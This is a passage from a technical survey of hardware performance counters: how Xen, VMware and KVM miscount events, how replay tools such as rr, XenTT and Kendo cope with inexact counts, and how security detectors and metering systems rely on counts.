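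The workaround can add at most one count per interrupt. If a profiler interrupts once every million branches, the error is no more than one in a million. Huey also noticed that some interrupts never reached the guest. The missing interrupts could affect software that uses them to track overflows, but they did not change the counter's value.

### A missing branch in VMware

Programs often run the CPUID instruction twice. The first CPUID returns which queries the processor supports, a conditional branch checks whether the query the program needs is among them, and the second CPUID makes that query. *VMWare CPUID Conditional Branch Performance Counter Bug* (O'Callahan, 2014) reports that in VMware guests, the conditional branch counter usually missed the branch between the two CPUID instructions. The counter included that branch on the same hardware outside a virtual machine, and in guests running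 under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

O'Callahan guessed that VMware was trying to reduce the number of exits. Both CPUID instructions need the hypervisor, so returning to the guest for the few instructions between them wastes time. The hypervisor can instead emulate those instructions and go straight to the second CPUID. The guest ends up in the right state, but the conditional branch never runs on the physical processor, so the hardware counter doesn't count it.

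According to O'Callahan's *rr In VMWare* (2015), a VMware developer later confirmed that "clever optimizations" in the hypervisor caused the problem. The developer also supplied a setting, `disable_hvsim_clusters`, that made rr work reliably, possibly with a slight slowdown. The word "clusters" suggests that VMware was handling groups of neighboring exits together, as O'Callahan had guessed, but his account of the confirmation doesn't include that detail.

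The hypervisor should have added the missing branch under Serebrin and Hecht's design. Broadcom mentions only the events for all instructions and all branches in its description of the hybrid setting, so VMware may never have applied the correction to the separate event for conditional branches.

The omission was also inconsistent. Running the program one instruction at a time or interfering with it in other ways made the omission disappear, and equivalent pieces of code could give different results. For rr, the usual problem was a branch that was missed during recording but counted during replay. Even so, O'Callahan found that recording the Firefox browser in VMware generally worked. Programs seldom need to check the processor's features more than a few times, so for most of them the count would miss only a few branches.

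### The wrong event in KVM

Event codes can change between chip designs. On older AMD processors, the code 00d1 selected a type of stalled cycle, in which the processor is waiting, but on Zen processors it selects retired conditional branches. Huey (2022), in *KVM*, found that KVM was still using the old meaning.

KVM did not pass the guest's code directly to the hardware. It first looked the code up in a table of common events, then requested the matching event from Linux's perf software. A guest on a Zen processor that wanted conditional branches therefore got the following result:

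1. The guest selected 00d1, the correct code for conditional branches on Zen.
2. KVM looked it up in the table for older processors and found "stalled cycles."
3. Linux had an up-to-date table, so it selected Zen's code for stalled cycles.
4. The guest received the number of stalled cycles as its branch count.

The hardware may have counted those cycles correctly, but the guest got no warning that it had received a different event. The users who ran into the problem were running rr on Zen 3 processors. Huey proposed a second table for Zen and later designs. The first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, so the mistake may have gone uncorrected for about five years.

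### Which tests would find these errors?

A known-count test could reveal all three errors, but it would need different features for each.

| Hypervisor | Error in the branch count | Size of the error | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xen | Too high | At most one per counter interrupt | An exact comparison, with counter interrupts on |
| VMware | Too low | One for each affected pair of CPUID instructions | An exact comparison, with CPUID pairs in the program |
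| KVM on Zen | Count of a different event | No fixed limit | A rough comparison |

The ten-million-instruction program described earlier has 4,999,997 conditional branches. One extra branch from Xen would be an error of about 0.00002%, so a tester who allowed a difference of 0.01% would miss it. The program has no CPUID instructions, so it would show no error under VMware, however strict the comparison. Under KVM on Zen, its count of stalled cycles could be very inaccurate, because a simple loop that rarely waits for data might have very few of them.

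Without a known count to compare against, the KVM error would be the easiest to overlook for its size. Most users would believe a reading of 600 million branches a second, even if the counter had actually counted stalled cycles. Another program might have far more branches and hardly any stalls, so no correction factor could convert a count of stalled cycles into a count of branches.

Repeating the measurement might make users suspicious, since the number of stalled cycles usually changes from run to run. But users who already expect counts to vary could dismiss the changes as noise. For a meter, confusing two events is a much more serious error than counting an occasional extra branch, and a simple test with a known answer would catch the confusion.

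### Why cloud providers withheld counters

Many cloud customers could not use performance counters at all. O'Callahan (2017), in *Deterministic Hardware Performance Counters And Information Leaks*, reports that rr worked well in guests at DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, but not at Amazon, where guests had no access to the counters. Later that year, Huey wrote that Amazon provided them to customers who had a whole physical machine to themselves.

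O'Callahan suggests that one reason was the risk of leaking information between guests. For example, if two guests share a cache, one can push the other's data out of it, so a customer whose cache misses suddenly rise may learn that a neighbor has become active. Serebrin and Hecht deliberately leave such effects in the count because they help a programmer understand why a program is slow. Leaks between guests matter much less when one customer controls every guest on the machine.

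O'Callahan argues that this risk does not apply to the counter rr uses, because that counter is deterministic. Other guests can't change how much a given sequence of instructions adds to it, so it can't reveal anything about them. He wanted Intel to identify the counters with this property so that cloud providers could safely offer them.

The logic is sound, but it depends on the counter being deterministic. O'Callahan puts the word "proven" in quotation marks and bases the claim of determinism on extensive testing, which can't rule out a rare exception. The virtual counter that the guest reads must also be deterministic. Xen's workaround broke this for conditional branches by making the count depend on interrupt timing, which activity elsewhere on the machine might affect.

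The argument also covers only the counter's value. A deterministic count would not fix any security flaws in the code that gives guests access to the counter. Xen kept its virtual PMU off by default for security reasons. In the discussion of Huey's report, Xen's developers recalled that the code had failed to save and restore some state properly. It had also passed guests' values to a control register without checking them, which could crash the machine. Another flaw let a guest choose where the processor wrote certain monitoring data, which could let the guest take control of the host.

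O'Callahan's proposal would also be useful for metering. The counters it would make available depend only on the program, and such counters are the easiest to check against a known count.

### More direct access in KVM

Until recently, KVM's virtual PMU had another fault that could be as hard to notice as the wrong event on Zen. KVM obtained its guests' counters through perf, so guests' events competed with the host's own for the same hardware counters. Xiong Zhang (2024), an engineer at Intel, explains that when the host needed all the counters, a guest's event stopped counting, and KVM had no way to notify the guest. *Mediated Passthrough vPMU for KVM*, a presentation by Google engineer Mingwei Zhang, shows a guest losing a counter this way to the host's watchdog, which uses one to detect a frozen processor.

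The size of this error depends on how long the guest goes without a counter. If it lost the counter for half of a steady program's run, it would miss about half the events. In *perf* (Liang, 2025), a December 2025 change to the kernel's counter software, the developers attribute "very poor vPMU accuracy" to competition between host and guest.

The change was part of a new design, the mediated virtual PMU, which gives the guest exclusive use of the hardware counters while it runs. Before the guest starts, Linux pauses the host's measurements that use the counters, and KVM loads the guest's saved values. The guest can then read and write the counters directly. When the host takes the counters back, KVM saves the guest's values and clears the hardware, and the host's measurements resume. The guest's counters must also stop whenever KVM's own code runs. Intel processors can switch them off automatically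 at each exit from the guest, while on AMD processors KVM sets them to count only guest work.

KVM still intercepts the guest's choice of event so that it can block events that might reveal something about the host. It no longer needs perf to find an equivalent event, which should prevent a mistranslation like the one on Zen. Xiong Zhang's proposal also included code to count an instruction as the guest's when KVM handles it for the guest, as Serebrin and Hecht had proposed for VMware.

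Linux's developers have since merged the design. The Linux kernel's *KVM mediated PMU support for 6.20* describes it as more accurate because guests no longer lose events to the host. However, the supporting tests measured speed and didn't compare the counts with a known value. In one test, profiling a set of standard programs from inside a guest slowed them by 33.62% with the old design and 6.21% with the new one. When the profiler had to keep switching between a larger number of events, the new design cut the slowdown from 79.32% to 10.45%.

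The new design is off by default, and an administrator has to choose one design for all the virtual machines on a host. Its main drawback is that the host can no longer use perf to measure what happens inside its guests. A cloud provider therefore can't give customers direct access to the counters and also use perf to meter the customers' work from outside. The provider would have to rely on the guest's own figures or find another way to measure.

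Other developers are extending the work. Ahmed (2026), in *KVM*, added support for AMD settings that let a guest running its own virtual machines count those machines' work separately. In May 2026, Dapeng Mi told Ahmed that KVM's counter tests had found no problems with either design on an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor, but he gave no accuracy figures. Chen (2026), in *KVM*, proposed in July to give guests another of Intel's fixed counters and a register that helps identify what is slowing a program down. Earlier attempts to do this under the old design had failed.

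*ARM64 PMU Partitioning* (Lewis, 2026) proposes dividing an Arm core's counters between host and guest instead of giving the guest the whole set. The host would lose the guest's share only while the guest was running on that core, and would always keep the dedicated instruction counter. A provider could then keep counting instructions from outside the virtual machine while the guest used other counters. The proposal was in its seventh version in May 2026.

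### Counters in confidential virtual machines

Even with direct access, a guest depends on the hypervisor to select the right events and to save and restore their counts without altering them. This is a particular problem for confidential virtual machines, whose hardware protection keeps the hypervisor from reading their memory but does not automatically cover the counters. If an ordinary hypervisor saves and restores the counters, it can read and change their values. For a confidential guest's counts to be trustworthy, the processor, or protected software running on it, would have to save and restore them instead.

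O'Callahan's argument about leaks concerns only what one guest can learn about another, but a confidential guest's secrets must also be protected from the host. If a program executes more branches for one secret value than for another, an exact branch count could help the host tell which value the program used. Frequent readings would reveal the most, since the host could match them to small pieces of the program. A meter that released only one total an hour would reveal much less.

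## How do replay tools work with inexact counters?

Deterministic replay means recording a program's inputs and timing so that a later run can repeat its execution exactly. Programmers use it mainly for bugs that appear in only a few runs, because once they have recorded a failure, they can replay it as often as they need. A counter error of one in a billion doesn't matter for most uses, but it can make a replay fail. Even so, rr and several other tools work on ordinary processors, whose counters are inexact.

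### Why the position has to be exact

A processor that starts from the same state and runs the same instructions produces the same results, so a replay tool needs to record only what comes from outside the program. When a program reads a file, for example, rr saves the data the operating system returns. During replay, rr stops the program at the same request, skips the real read and copies the saved data into memory. The program reaches each request by itself, so rr doesn't need a counter to find it.

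Interruptions are harder to repeat because nothing in the program marks where they happened. For example, two threads might each add one to a shared total of 10. Thread A reads 10 and adds one, but just before it writes 11, the operating system switches to thread B, which also reads 10 and writes 11. Thread A then resumes and writes 11 again, so one addition is lost. If the switch came one instruction later in the replay, thread B would read 11 and write 12, and the bug would not occur.

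rr runs only one thread at a time, so two threads never change memory at the same moment, and it records where each switch happened. It also records where signals, the notifications that Linux sends to programs, interrupted the program. To repeat these events, rr needs a number that has the same value at the same point in both runs. The number doesn't have to be correct, because a steady overcount would be the same in both runs.

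### Choosing an event

The count of retired instructions would be ideal for identifying a point in a run if it were deterministic, because it would be different at every point. But interrupts and page faults make it vary from run to run. Weaver and colleagues point out that subtracting the interrupts afterward doesn't help software that has to stop a program after exactly one million instructions, because the hardware triggers on the uncorrected count.

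The count of all retired branches is almost as informative. A program can return to an earlier instruction only by branching, so the branch count and the address of the current instruction together identify a position in the program's execution. A string instruction is the exception because it can repeat thousands of times at one address without a branch. Tools that use this method also record RCX, the register that tracks the instruction's progress. Interrupts also add to the count of all branches. An operating system or hypervisor can detect most of those interrupts, but rr runs as an ordinary program and can't.

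rr therefore counts retired conditional branches. In 2017, O'Callahan and colleagues described this as the only deterministic event on modern Intel processors. It is a much coarser measure of position, because calls, returns and unconditional jumps do not add to it. A program can execute many instructions, and even reach the same instruction several times, while the count stays the same. To tell these positions apart, rr also records the contents of the general-purpose registers, which hold the values the program is working on, and the instruction's address.

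### Stopping at the recorded position

rr can set the counter to interrupt the program after a chosen number of branches, but the interrupt arrives late because of skid. O'Callahan and colleagues often saw dozens more instructions retire first. If rr set the interrupt for the exact target, the program would already have passed it by the time it stopped. rr therefore sets the interrupt early and covers the remaining distance with a breakpoint, which stops the program whenever it reaches a particular instruction.

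In the invented example below, a signal arrived during recording when the program had completed 1,000,000 conditional branches. The program was inside a small function that contains no conditional branches. A loop calls this function twice per pass, first with the value 4 in a register and then with 9. Each pass contains 40 conditional branches. The signal arrived during a call with the value 9.

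For the replay, rr sets the interrupt for 999,900 branches, and the program stops 12 branches late. rr then places a breakpoint at the recorded instruction and lets the program continue.

| Invented example: where the program stops | Conditional branches | Value in the register | What rr does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter interrupt | 999,912 | (not yet relevant) | Sets the breakpoint |
| Breakpoint | 999,920 | 4 | Continues, count too low |
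| Breakpoint | 999,920 | 9 | Continues, count too low |
| Breakpoint | 999,960 | 4 | Continues, count too low |
| Breakpoint | 999,960 | 9 | Continues, count too low |
| Breakpoint | 1,000,000 | 4 | Continues, register differs |
| Breakpoint | 1,000,000 | 9 | Delivers the signal |

The skid could have been 5 branches or 50 without changing the result. The interrupt only has to stop the program somewhere before the target, but the count rr reads after each stop has to be exact, because rr then relies on it.

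The margin must be larger than the longest likely delay. An unnecessarily large margin slows the replay, because the program may reach the breakpoint many more times, and each stop requires switching from the program to rr and back.

### Positions that look the same

The branch count and registers together can still fail to identify a position. O'Callahan and colleagues give the example of an endless loop of two instructions, where the first adds 1 to a number in memory and the second jumps back. Only the number in memory changes on each pass, while the registers and the count of conditional branches stay the same. If a signal arrived during the loop, rr could not tell which pass to stop on. They consider such code very rare, and it affects an ordinary replay only if an interruption happens there.

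The problem became more noticeable when rr added reverse execution, which lets a programmer step backward from a failure to its cause. Reverse execution can require stopping the program very often and comparing many stopping points, so ambiguous positions come up more often. O'Callahan and colleagues found a few real programs in which one function called another several times, with no conditional branches in either, and the registers held the same values during two of the calls. In the example above, this would happen if both calls passed the value 4.

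They solved this by adding some data from the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps information about the functions it is running. The stack includes the address to which each call will return, which normally differs between calls made from different places. By 2017, they had seen no new failures of this kind for a couple of years. The method would still fail on the endless loop, since its stack doesn't change either.

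### When the processor discards a transaction

Failed hardware transactions caused a more serious problem because they made the branch count itself unreliable. *Handling Hardware Lock Elision In rr* (O'Callahan, 2016) describes how a programmer came across the problem while using rr to investigate intermittent failures in Servo, a browser engine. Servo used a new version of a library for locks, which prevent two threads from changing the same data at once.

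The library used an Intel feature called hardware lock elision, which runs the code protected by a lock as a transaction. Because the ordinary counter includes branches from failed transactions, its total depended on how many transactions failed. rr couldn't fix this by reporting the feature as missing, because older processors ignore the instructions that request it, so programs can use them without checking for support.

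Intel's setting for excluding failed transactions seemed to be the answer, but Linux doesn't allow a counter with this setting to trigger interrupts. If it did, the following could happen:

1. The counter reaches its limit in the middle of a transaction and triggers an interrupt.
2. The interrupt makes the transaction fail, and the processor restores the counter to its value before the transaction.
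3. The kernel finds that the counter is below its limit and resumes the program.
4. The program starts the transaction again, and the counter reaches its limit at the same place.

The program would never get any further. O'Callahan solved this by counting conditional branches with two counters. An ordinary counter triggers the interrupt, while a counter that excludes failed transactions measures the program's position. Failed transactions can make the interrupt arrive early, but this does no harm because rr is already designed to stop early and move forward.

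The second counter also had an error. It counts the same branches as the ordinary counter, minus those in failed transactions, so its count should never be higher. But when O'Callahan measured `ls`, a program that lists files, the ordinary counter gave 1,994,374 and the second gave 1,994,382. He attributed the eight extra branches to a fault in the hardware or possibly the kernel. rr now uses the lower of the two counts. This works unless the fault occurs in code that also has failed transactions, in which case both counts could be too high. O'Callahan could only hope that this combination was rare.

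### ReVirt and XenTT

Stopping early is an older practice than rr. Weaver and colleagues describe its use in ReVirt, which recorded a whole virtual machine so that administrators could analyze a break-in afterward. ReVirt counted all retired branches on AMD processors, although interrupts disturbed that count. It set the counter to overflow before the target, corrected the count and then ran one instruction at a time until it reached the target. A later system for running threads in a repeatable order did the same with retired instructions.

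Single-stepping, or running one instruction at a time, is slow because the processor stops after each instruction, but it lets the tool count every instruction itself. With a breakpoint, the program runs at full speed between visits to the recorded instruction.

*Abstractions for Practical Virtual Machine Replay* (Burtsev, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) describes XenTT, a replay system for the Xen hypervisor that uses single-stepping. On the Nehalem server used in the paper, counter interrupts usually arrived only a few instructions late, but the delay sometimes exceeded a hundred clock cycles. XenTT identifies a position by the branch count, the instruction's address and the value of the RCX register. It counts branches in software while single-stepping, because some instruction sequences give a different hardware count when interrupted.

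If the count goes wrong at other times, XenTT uses a heuristic to correct it. When the instruction's address suggests that the program is in the right place and the counter is only slightly off, XenTT changes the count to match the recording. This is reasonable for a replay tool, which has a recorded value to refer to and must continue the replay, but it could hide a small real difference between the two runs. A meter that measured a job only once would have no earlier value to use for such a correction.

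### Kendo's clocks

Olszewski, Ansel and Amarasinghe (2009) designed Kendo to make recording unnecessary. In a multithreaded program, the order in which threads acquire a lock usually depends on small differences in timing. Kendo makes this order the same in every run by giving each thread a clock that advances as the thread completes stores. A thread can try to take a lock only when its clock is behind those of all the other threads, and a fixed rule breaks ties.

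Suppose thread A requests a lock after 40,000 stores and thread B requests it after 30,000. Even if thread A makes its request first in real time, it has to wait until thread B's clock has passed its own, so thread B takes the lock first in every run. If interrupts could add to the clocks, two threads with nearly equal clocks might take the lock in a different order from one run to the next.

For Kendo, Olszewski and colleagues first tried counting retired instructions and retired loads, but both counts seemed to include interrupts, for reasons they did not know. The count of retired stores did not. They tested Kendo on an Intel Core 2 Quad, and Weaver and colleagues later confirmed that the Core2's store count is exact. On the other x86 processors where Weaver and colleagues could count stores, however, interrupts and page faults added to the total. Olszewski and colleagues had looked specifically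 for an event that would work across processor designs, so even an event chosen for portability can be exact on one processor and inexact on others.

Kendo handles skid by waiting for late interrupts. Each thread's counter triggers an interrupt after a fixed number of stores, between 800 and 20,000 in the paper's tests, and the interrupt handler advances the thread's clock. Before a thread reads its clock, it checks the counter for an overflow that the handler has not yet processed. If it finds one, it waits for the handler to finish. Kendo doesn't need to stop a thread at an exact instruction, so a late interrupt causes a short delay but doesn't change the order in which threads acquire locks.

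Across nine test programs with four threads each, Kendo added 16% to the running time on average. The worst case, a lighting simulation that acquired nearly a million locks a second, ran about 53% slower. Kendo's guarantee covers only programs that use locks whenever threads share data. Kendo also pauses the clocks during memory allocation, because the allocator may execute a different number of stores each time several threads call it at once.

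### Checks at startup

rr tests the counter before it begins recording by running its loop of 500 conditional branches. surki (2020) posted the result of a failed test on an Amazon cloud machine. The perf tool seemed to work normally there and counted 238,616 branches of all kinds in one run of `ls`. But when surki selected the conditional-branch event that rr uses, perf reported zero. rr refused to start and gave the message "Got 0 branch events, expected at least 500."

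A more general test of whether the machine's counters worked would have missed this fault. But the message mentions only a minimum, so a small overcount, like the 501 branches that some Xen guests reported, would need a separate check. A minimum also wouldn't reliably catch the kind of error Huey found on Zen processors, where KVM gave guests a count of stalled cycles instead of branches, because that count could also be above 500. On Zen, rr also depends on the user turning off SpecLockMap.

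A startup test runs one simple loop for a moment, so it can't show that the counter will stay exact over the next four billion branches of a real program that uses transactions, string instructions and other features.

### How a replay exposes a bad count

The replay provides a much longer test. *How To Track Down Divergence Bugs In rr* (O'Callahan, 2016) explains that rr saves the registers and the branch count for most recorded events, including signals, thread switches and many requests to the operating system. During replay, rr compares the saved values with the current ones. If they differ, the replay has diverged from the recording and rr stops with an error.

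Almost any change in a program's path also changes its number of conditional branches, so rr usually detects a divergence soon after it happens. The values that differ can help identify the cause. In one error that O'Callahan reproduces, a register held 0 in the replay but 255 in the recording, while the branch counts were identical at 4,473,519,809. The program had almost certainly followed the right path with incorrect data. If the registers matched and only the branch count differed, the counter would be an obvious possible cause.

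In the same example, the counts from two runs matched exactly after more than four billion branches. rr makes this comparison routinely, and every successful replay of a long recording is similar evidence that the counter is deterministic on that machine, though not that the count is correct.

A miscount at an interruption can make the replay diverge from the recording. If the counter added one extra branch during the replay of the earlier example, it would read 1,000,001 when the program reached the right place. Because that count would not match the recorded one, rr would let the program continue, and the signal would arrive in the wrong place or not at all.

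Some divergences take longer to appear. For speed, rr handles many common requests to the operating system without stopping the program, and makes no comparison at those points. A developer can turn this shortcut off so that rr checks at every request, or make rr switch threads after every few branches, although this is often too slow to be practical. rr can also save checksums of the program's memory, which reveal wrong data that hasn't yet reached a register.

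Even with these tools, finding the cause can be very difficult. O'Callahan counts misbehavior of the conditional-branch counter among the hardest bugs rr's developers have faced and writes, "These are agony." He recommends studying Intel's errata, reading the kernel's source code and testing many combinations of processor and virtual machine. Burtsev and colleagues report that ReVirt's developers spent two months on a single divergence caused by the order of page faults and interrupts.

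XenTT checks its position in a similar way. Whenever the replayed system requests a recorded value, XenTT confirms that the recording contains that request at that point. Burtsev and colleagues say these requests are frequent enough to give high confidence in the position. They also say a malicious system might be able to confuse the replay engine about its state, and for such cases they suggest comparing a hardware log of every branch taken.

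### Counting in software

A replay tool can avoid hardware counters by adding its own counting instructions to the program. *Software Counters mode rr*, a modified version of rr by the developer sidkshatriya, does this for both recording and replay. It is meant for cloud machines and containers where users can't access hardware counters, and for processors whose counters are unreliable. A software count increases only when the program runs the added instructions, so interrupts can't add to it.

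By default, the modified rr inserts these instructions while the program is running. sidkshatriya acknowledges that this slows the program and can be fragile. Programmers who have the source code can reduce both problems by using a compiler plugin to add the instructions in advance. In *A tool to reverse debug OCaml/other binary runs*, sidkshatriya reports recording and replaying all but one test in the OCaml compiler's test suite. The tool did not count inside code that a program generates as it runs, as web browsers do with JavaScript, but sidkshatriya expected debugging to work in most such cases anyway. A later version added support for 64-bit Arm.

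sidkshatriya gives no figure for the slowdown. Intel has published figures for PinPlay, a replay tool based on Pin that also works without performance counters. According to Intel's *PinPlay FAQ*, recording the SPEC 2006 programs took 98 times as long as running them normally, and replaying them took 11 times as long. For a set of parallel programs with at least four threads, the figures were 197 and 37. By comparison, O'Callahan and colleagues report a slowdown of less than a factor of two for rr on important programs that do little in parallel. But PinPlay's cost depends on how often a program uses memory and how much its threads share, so most of it probably comes from recording memory accesses. Counting branches alone should be much cheaper.

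Counting branches can take as little as one added instruction per branch. *Exploiting Precognition In Binary Instrumentation Of rr Replays* (O'Callahan, 2020) describes how rr remix, a tool for analyzing rr's recordings, does it. Before each conditional branch, remix inserts an instruction that adds one to a number in memory. But this instruction also changes the processor's flags, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and the branch uses those flags to decide where to go. Often a comparison before the branch sets the flags again, so remix can safely put its instruction before the comparison.

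If the comparison reads from an invalid address, however, the program may stop there, after remix has counted a branch that never ran. An ordinary instrumentation tool needs extra machinery to recover from this. The recording shows whether the program will stop at such a fault, so remix can end that step of the replay before the faulting instruction. O'Callahan (2020), in *rr remix*, reports that remix was faster than both DynamoRIO and Valgrind in a test with a C++ compiler, even though remix was replaying a recording and the other two were instrumenting a normal run.

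remix can replay recordings on machines without performance counters, but a hardware counter has usually supplied the branch counts in the recording. The software count therefore has to match a hardware count, which ordinary replay never requires. If the hardware had counted some instruction twice, remix would reach the right place with a lower count and fail to recognize it, unless it imitated the error. Its use on recordings that customers submit is thus some evidence that the hardware counts conditional branches correctly as well as repeatably. O'Callahan doesn't present it as a test of accuracy, though, or say how many recordings it has replayed.

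### Cooperative programs

rr's exactness also depends on controlling what the program can do. Some x86 instructions give different results each time, even without an interruption. One reads a clock, so rr makes the processor stop there and records the answer. Another generates random numbers. O'Callahan and colleagues had found it in only one place, a standard C++ library, and rr modifies that library as it runs. The CPUID instruction can reveal which core the program is using, so rr keeps the program on one core, and on the same core during replay.

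rr also has to keep other software and devices from changing the program's memory without its knowledge. It turns off memory sharing with the sound and display systems, and it blocks direct access to the GPU. Its record of success is therefore for work done on a CPU, under conditions that its developers chose.

These measures work because ordinary programs rarely do anything rr can't handle, and because users report the cases where they do. O'Callahan and colleagues assume that programs may contain bugs but will not try to defeat the recording. A program written to do so could use the two-instruction loop described above, which can run indefinitely without adding any conditional branches to the count.

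## What happens when someone gains from a wrong count?

Security software can't assume, as rr's developers do, that programs will cooperate, because the author of a malicious program gains if its counts look normal. In paid computing, the provider gains from a high count and the customer from a low one.

### Counts as an alarm

Some proposed security tools use performance counters to detect return-oriented programming. In this type of attack, someone who can't add code to a program strings together fragments of its existing code. Each fragment is a few instructions long and ends with a return instruction. The processor predicts that a return will go back to where the program called a function, but the attacker's returns have no matching calls, so these predictions keep turning out wrong.

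*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) tests Wang and Backer's proposed detector, which works this way. The counter interrupts the processor after every six mispredicted returns, and the detector checks how many instructions have retired since the last interrupt. Six fragments of about three instructions each make 18, so a count of 18 or fewer raises an alarm. An error of three instructions, negligible in a long program, is a sixth of this limit.

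Das and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by making the counter interrupt more often, since each interrupt arrives late and can add to the count. The detector recognized the attack in 19.17% of its opportunities when the counter interrupted after every six mispredicted returns, 11.67% after every three, 9.17% after every two and 0% after every one.

The paper attributes the decline to nondeterminism, but a steady overcount could have the same effect. In one of the attacks, six fragments contain at most 15 instructions in total. If each of six interrupts added one to the count, it could reach 21 and exceed the limit every time. The detector was also poor to begin with, giving 79 correct alarms and 2,019 false ones in a related test.

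Das and colleagues then showed that an attacker could disturb the counts enough to escape this detector, whatever its settings. Tests on ordinary programs can't rule out such an attack, because they measure how large the error usually is, and an attacker needs only one program for which it is large.

### How much variation is too much?

The same researchers reviewed nearly 100 papers that used or discussed performance counters. More than 45% of the papers on performance analysis, high-performance computing and operating systems did not recommend using the counters, mainly because counts varied between runs or because events differed between processors. All 41 security papers recommended using the counters. Only four of the 41 acknowledged nondeterminism, and none tried to correct for it.

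The contrast between fields is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Das and colleagues chose the 56 papers in their main group from work that had mentioned nondeterminism, so those papers' authors already knew of the problem. Das and colleagues also classified a security paper as recommending counters if it used them for its main purpose. But the security papers' neglect of measurement error is striking even without the comparison.

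Das and colleagues argue that a variation of just 1% to 5% in counts can make a security model perform poorly, a range they take from an earlier study by Malone and colleagues. Whether a 5% error matters depends on how much the counts differ between normal and malicious programs. A detector can tolerate that error if an attack doubles a count, but the same error can hide an attack that changes the count by 3%.

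They also repeated some of Weaver and McKee's tests on three newer Intel designs (Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake). They ran 21 short assembly programs 100 times each and compared the counters with Pin and with their own tool, which stopped after every instruction. The two software tools gave the exact number of instructions and branches for these programs, while the hardware counters overcounted both by at least one.

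Page faults accounted for most of the excess. In a test written to provoke them, a program of 1,543 instructions caused 512 page faults, and the counter read 2,055, exactly one extra count per fault. Real programs have far fewer page faults per instruction, so their error is much smaller than this test's 33%.

The large undercount that Das and colleagues report for one program comes from a difference in units. The program wrote a million bytes with a repeated string instruction. Software tools would count each repetition, giving 1,000,007 instructions, but the hardware counted 253. As Das and colleagues explain, the hardware counts the whole repetition once, which reduces the expected total to eight. A million bytes fill about 245 pages of memory, and the hardware's usual error of one extra count per page fault brings the total to 253.

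In another experiment, the problem was assigning events to the wrong program. Das and colleagues collected counts from 313 malicious programs and from ordinary ones such as web browsers and media players, then trained standard classifiers to tell them apart. Some earlier detectors checked which program was running only when the counter triggered an interrupt, so their counts could include another program's events if the operating system had switched programs since the last interrupt.

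Saving and restoring the counts at every context switch raised the average score for separating malicious from ordinary programs only from 87% to 89%. It helped more when a classifier also had to identify the family of malware, raising the score by about 8 percentage points on average and by 32 for one family. One malicious program went through 11,735 switches in a minute, and Das and colleagues estimate that about 15% of its data was contaminated or incomplete. They conclude that counters are too fragile to be the only evidence for this kind of security decision.

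### Learning the normal counts

Even perfect counts would be hard to use to detect attacks if a program's normal behavior varied a lot. Bove and Panzer (2024) tested this on small RISC-V devices in *R5Detect*. Their system records a program's counts in advance and looks for later deviations. Trusted software called a secure monitor controls the counters and keeps separate values for each protected part of the system, so an attacker who takes over an application can't change the counts.

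Changing an encryption program's input altered the six counts studied by at most 0.4%, while modifying the program to imitate an attack changed the count of one type of jump by 95%. An image decoder was much less predictable. Two harmless images changed its count of integer arithmetic instructions by 42.5% and 32.2%, but a simulated attack changed it by only 14.9%. The attack was clear from counts of other events, but one of the test boards could count only two programmable events at a time.

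Bove and Panzer did not observe the overcounting that others had found on x86, though they say RISC-V needs more research. The code that handles interrupts still added its own events to the count, which can trigger a false alarm. They agree that security should not depend on counters alone, but disagree with those who would dismiss counters completely.

### Calculating the counts instead

A system doesn't need to learn which counts are normal if it can calculate the possible counts from the program's code. Pott, Wilke and colleagues (2026) do this in *HPCCFA* to check whether an attacker has diverted a program from its permitted paths. The program runs inside an enclave, a protected environment that the operating system can't read or alter. Each time the program leaves the enclave, a security monitor records the counter values and the program's position. A second enclave then checks whether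 any permitted path between the last two positions could have produced those counts.

The check works only with events that always give the same count for the same instructions, so Pott and colleagues excluded cache misses and stalled cycles. On their RISC-V board, they used retired instructions, retired integer loads, and a combined count of conditional branches and jumps. They ran short sections of code containing each of the board's instructions to learn which events each one triggers. They could then predict a path's counts by adding up the effects of its instructions.

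Loops make the prediction harder because the program may repeat them any number of times. Pott and colleagues write the condition as

*m* = *p* + *x*<sub>0</sub>*v*<sub>0</sub> + … + *x<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>*

where *m* is the set of measured counts, *p* is the contribution of a path without loops, each *v* is the contribution of one pass through a loop, and each *x* is a whole number of passes, possibly zero. If no choice of *x* fits, the program must have left its permitted paths.

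| Invented example | Instructions | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Path without loops | 100 | 10 |
| One pass through loop A | 7 | 1 |
| One pass through loop B | 8 | 1 |

If the path contains only loop A, a reading of 170 instructions and 20 branches matches ten passes, while a reading of 173 instructions and 20 branches matches no number of passes, which reveals an attack. If the path also contains loop B, seven passes through A and three through B would produce that second reading. Every instruction count from 170 to 180 is then possible with 20 branches. More loops make more readings possible, so small changes become harder to detect.

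This was the main weakness in the tests. Pott and colleagues simulated attacks on recorded runs of two programs by inserting, removing or replacing small blocks of code, or by randomly changing the counts by up to 10%. For a "Hello, World!" program, the basic version rejected over 92% of the altered segments. The table gives the results for a cryptographic program with much longer segments.

| Version | Altered segments rejected | Rejected, weighted by number of instructions |
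|---|---|---|
| Three counters | 74–80% | 0% |
| 17 simulated counters | 89–100% | 0–13% for changed blocks, 100% for random changes |
| 17 simulated counters and many more exits | 100% | 100% |

The first version caught changes in short segments but missed them in the long ones, where the program did nearly all its work. Even changing the counts by up to 10% usually gave a combination that a permitted path could have produced. Checking whether the program could have produced a meter's total can therefore fail to catch a false one.

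Adding exits solved the problem by dividing the run into 102,619 segments instead of 30, but it increased the program's running time from 0.81 seconds to 11.7. Checking the counts took another 23 minutes on a separate server. Only 788 of the segments were distinct, so reusing earlier results could cut the checking time to just over a minute. The board could not run 17 counters at once, and the method does not yet support recursion, in which a function calls itself.

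Pott and colleagues protect the readings by letting only the security monitor configure the counters. The monitor starts them just before the program enters its enclave, stops them when it leaves, and subtracts the small, fixed number of its own instructions that were counted. Only the checking enclave can read the results, because the counts could reveal secrets about the program's path. The monitor also withholds the program's output until the check succeeds. The method is meant to work even if an attacker controls the whole operating system, but it assumes that the processor and the monitor have no faults, so it offers no defense against a counter that miscounts.

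### Who measures a paid computation?

Tople, Park and colleagues point out in *VeriCount* that both a cloud provider and its client have an incentive to misstate how much the client used. Neither has much reason to accept the other's figures. Their proposed system measures the client's use of processor time, memory, the network and storage from inside the enclave that runs the client's program. According to *S-FaaS* (2018), a related proposal for paid computing, VeriCount uses software checks to isolate the client's code from the code that measures it.

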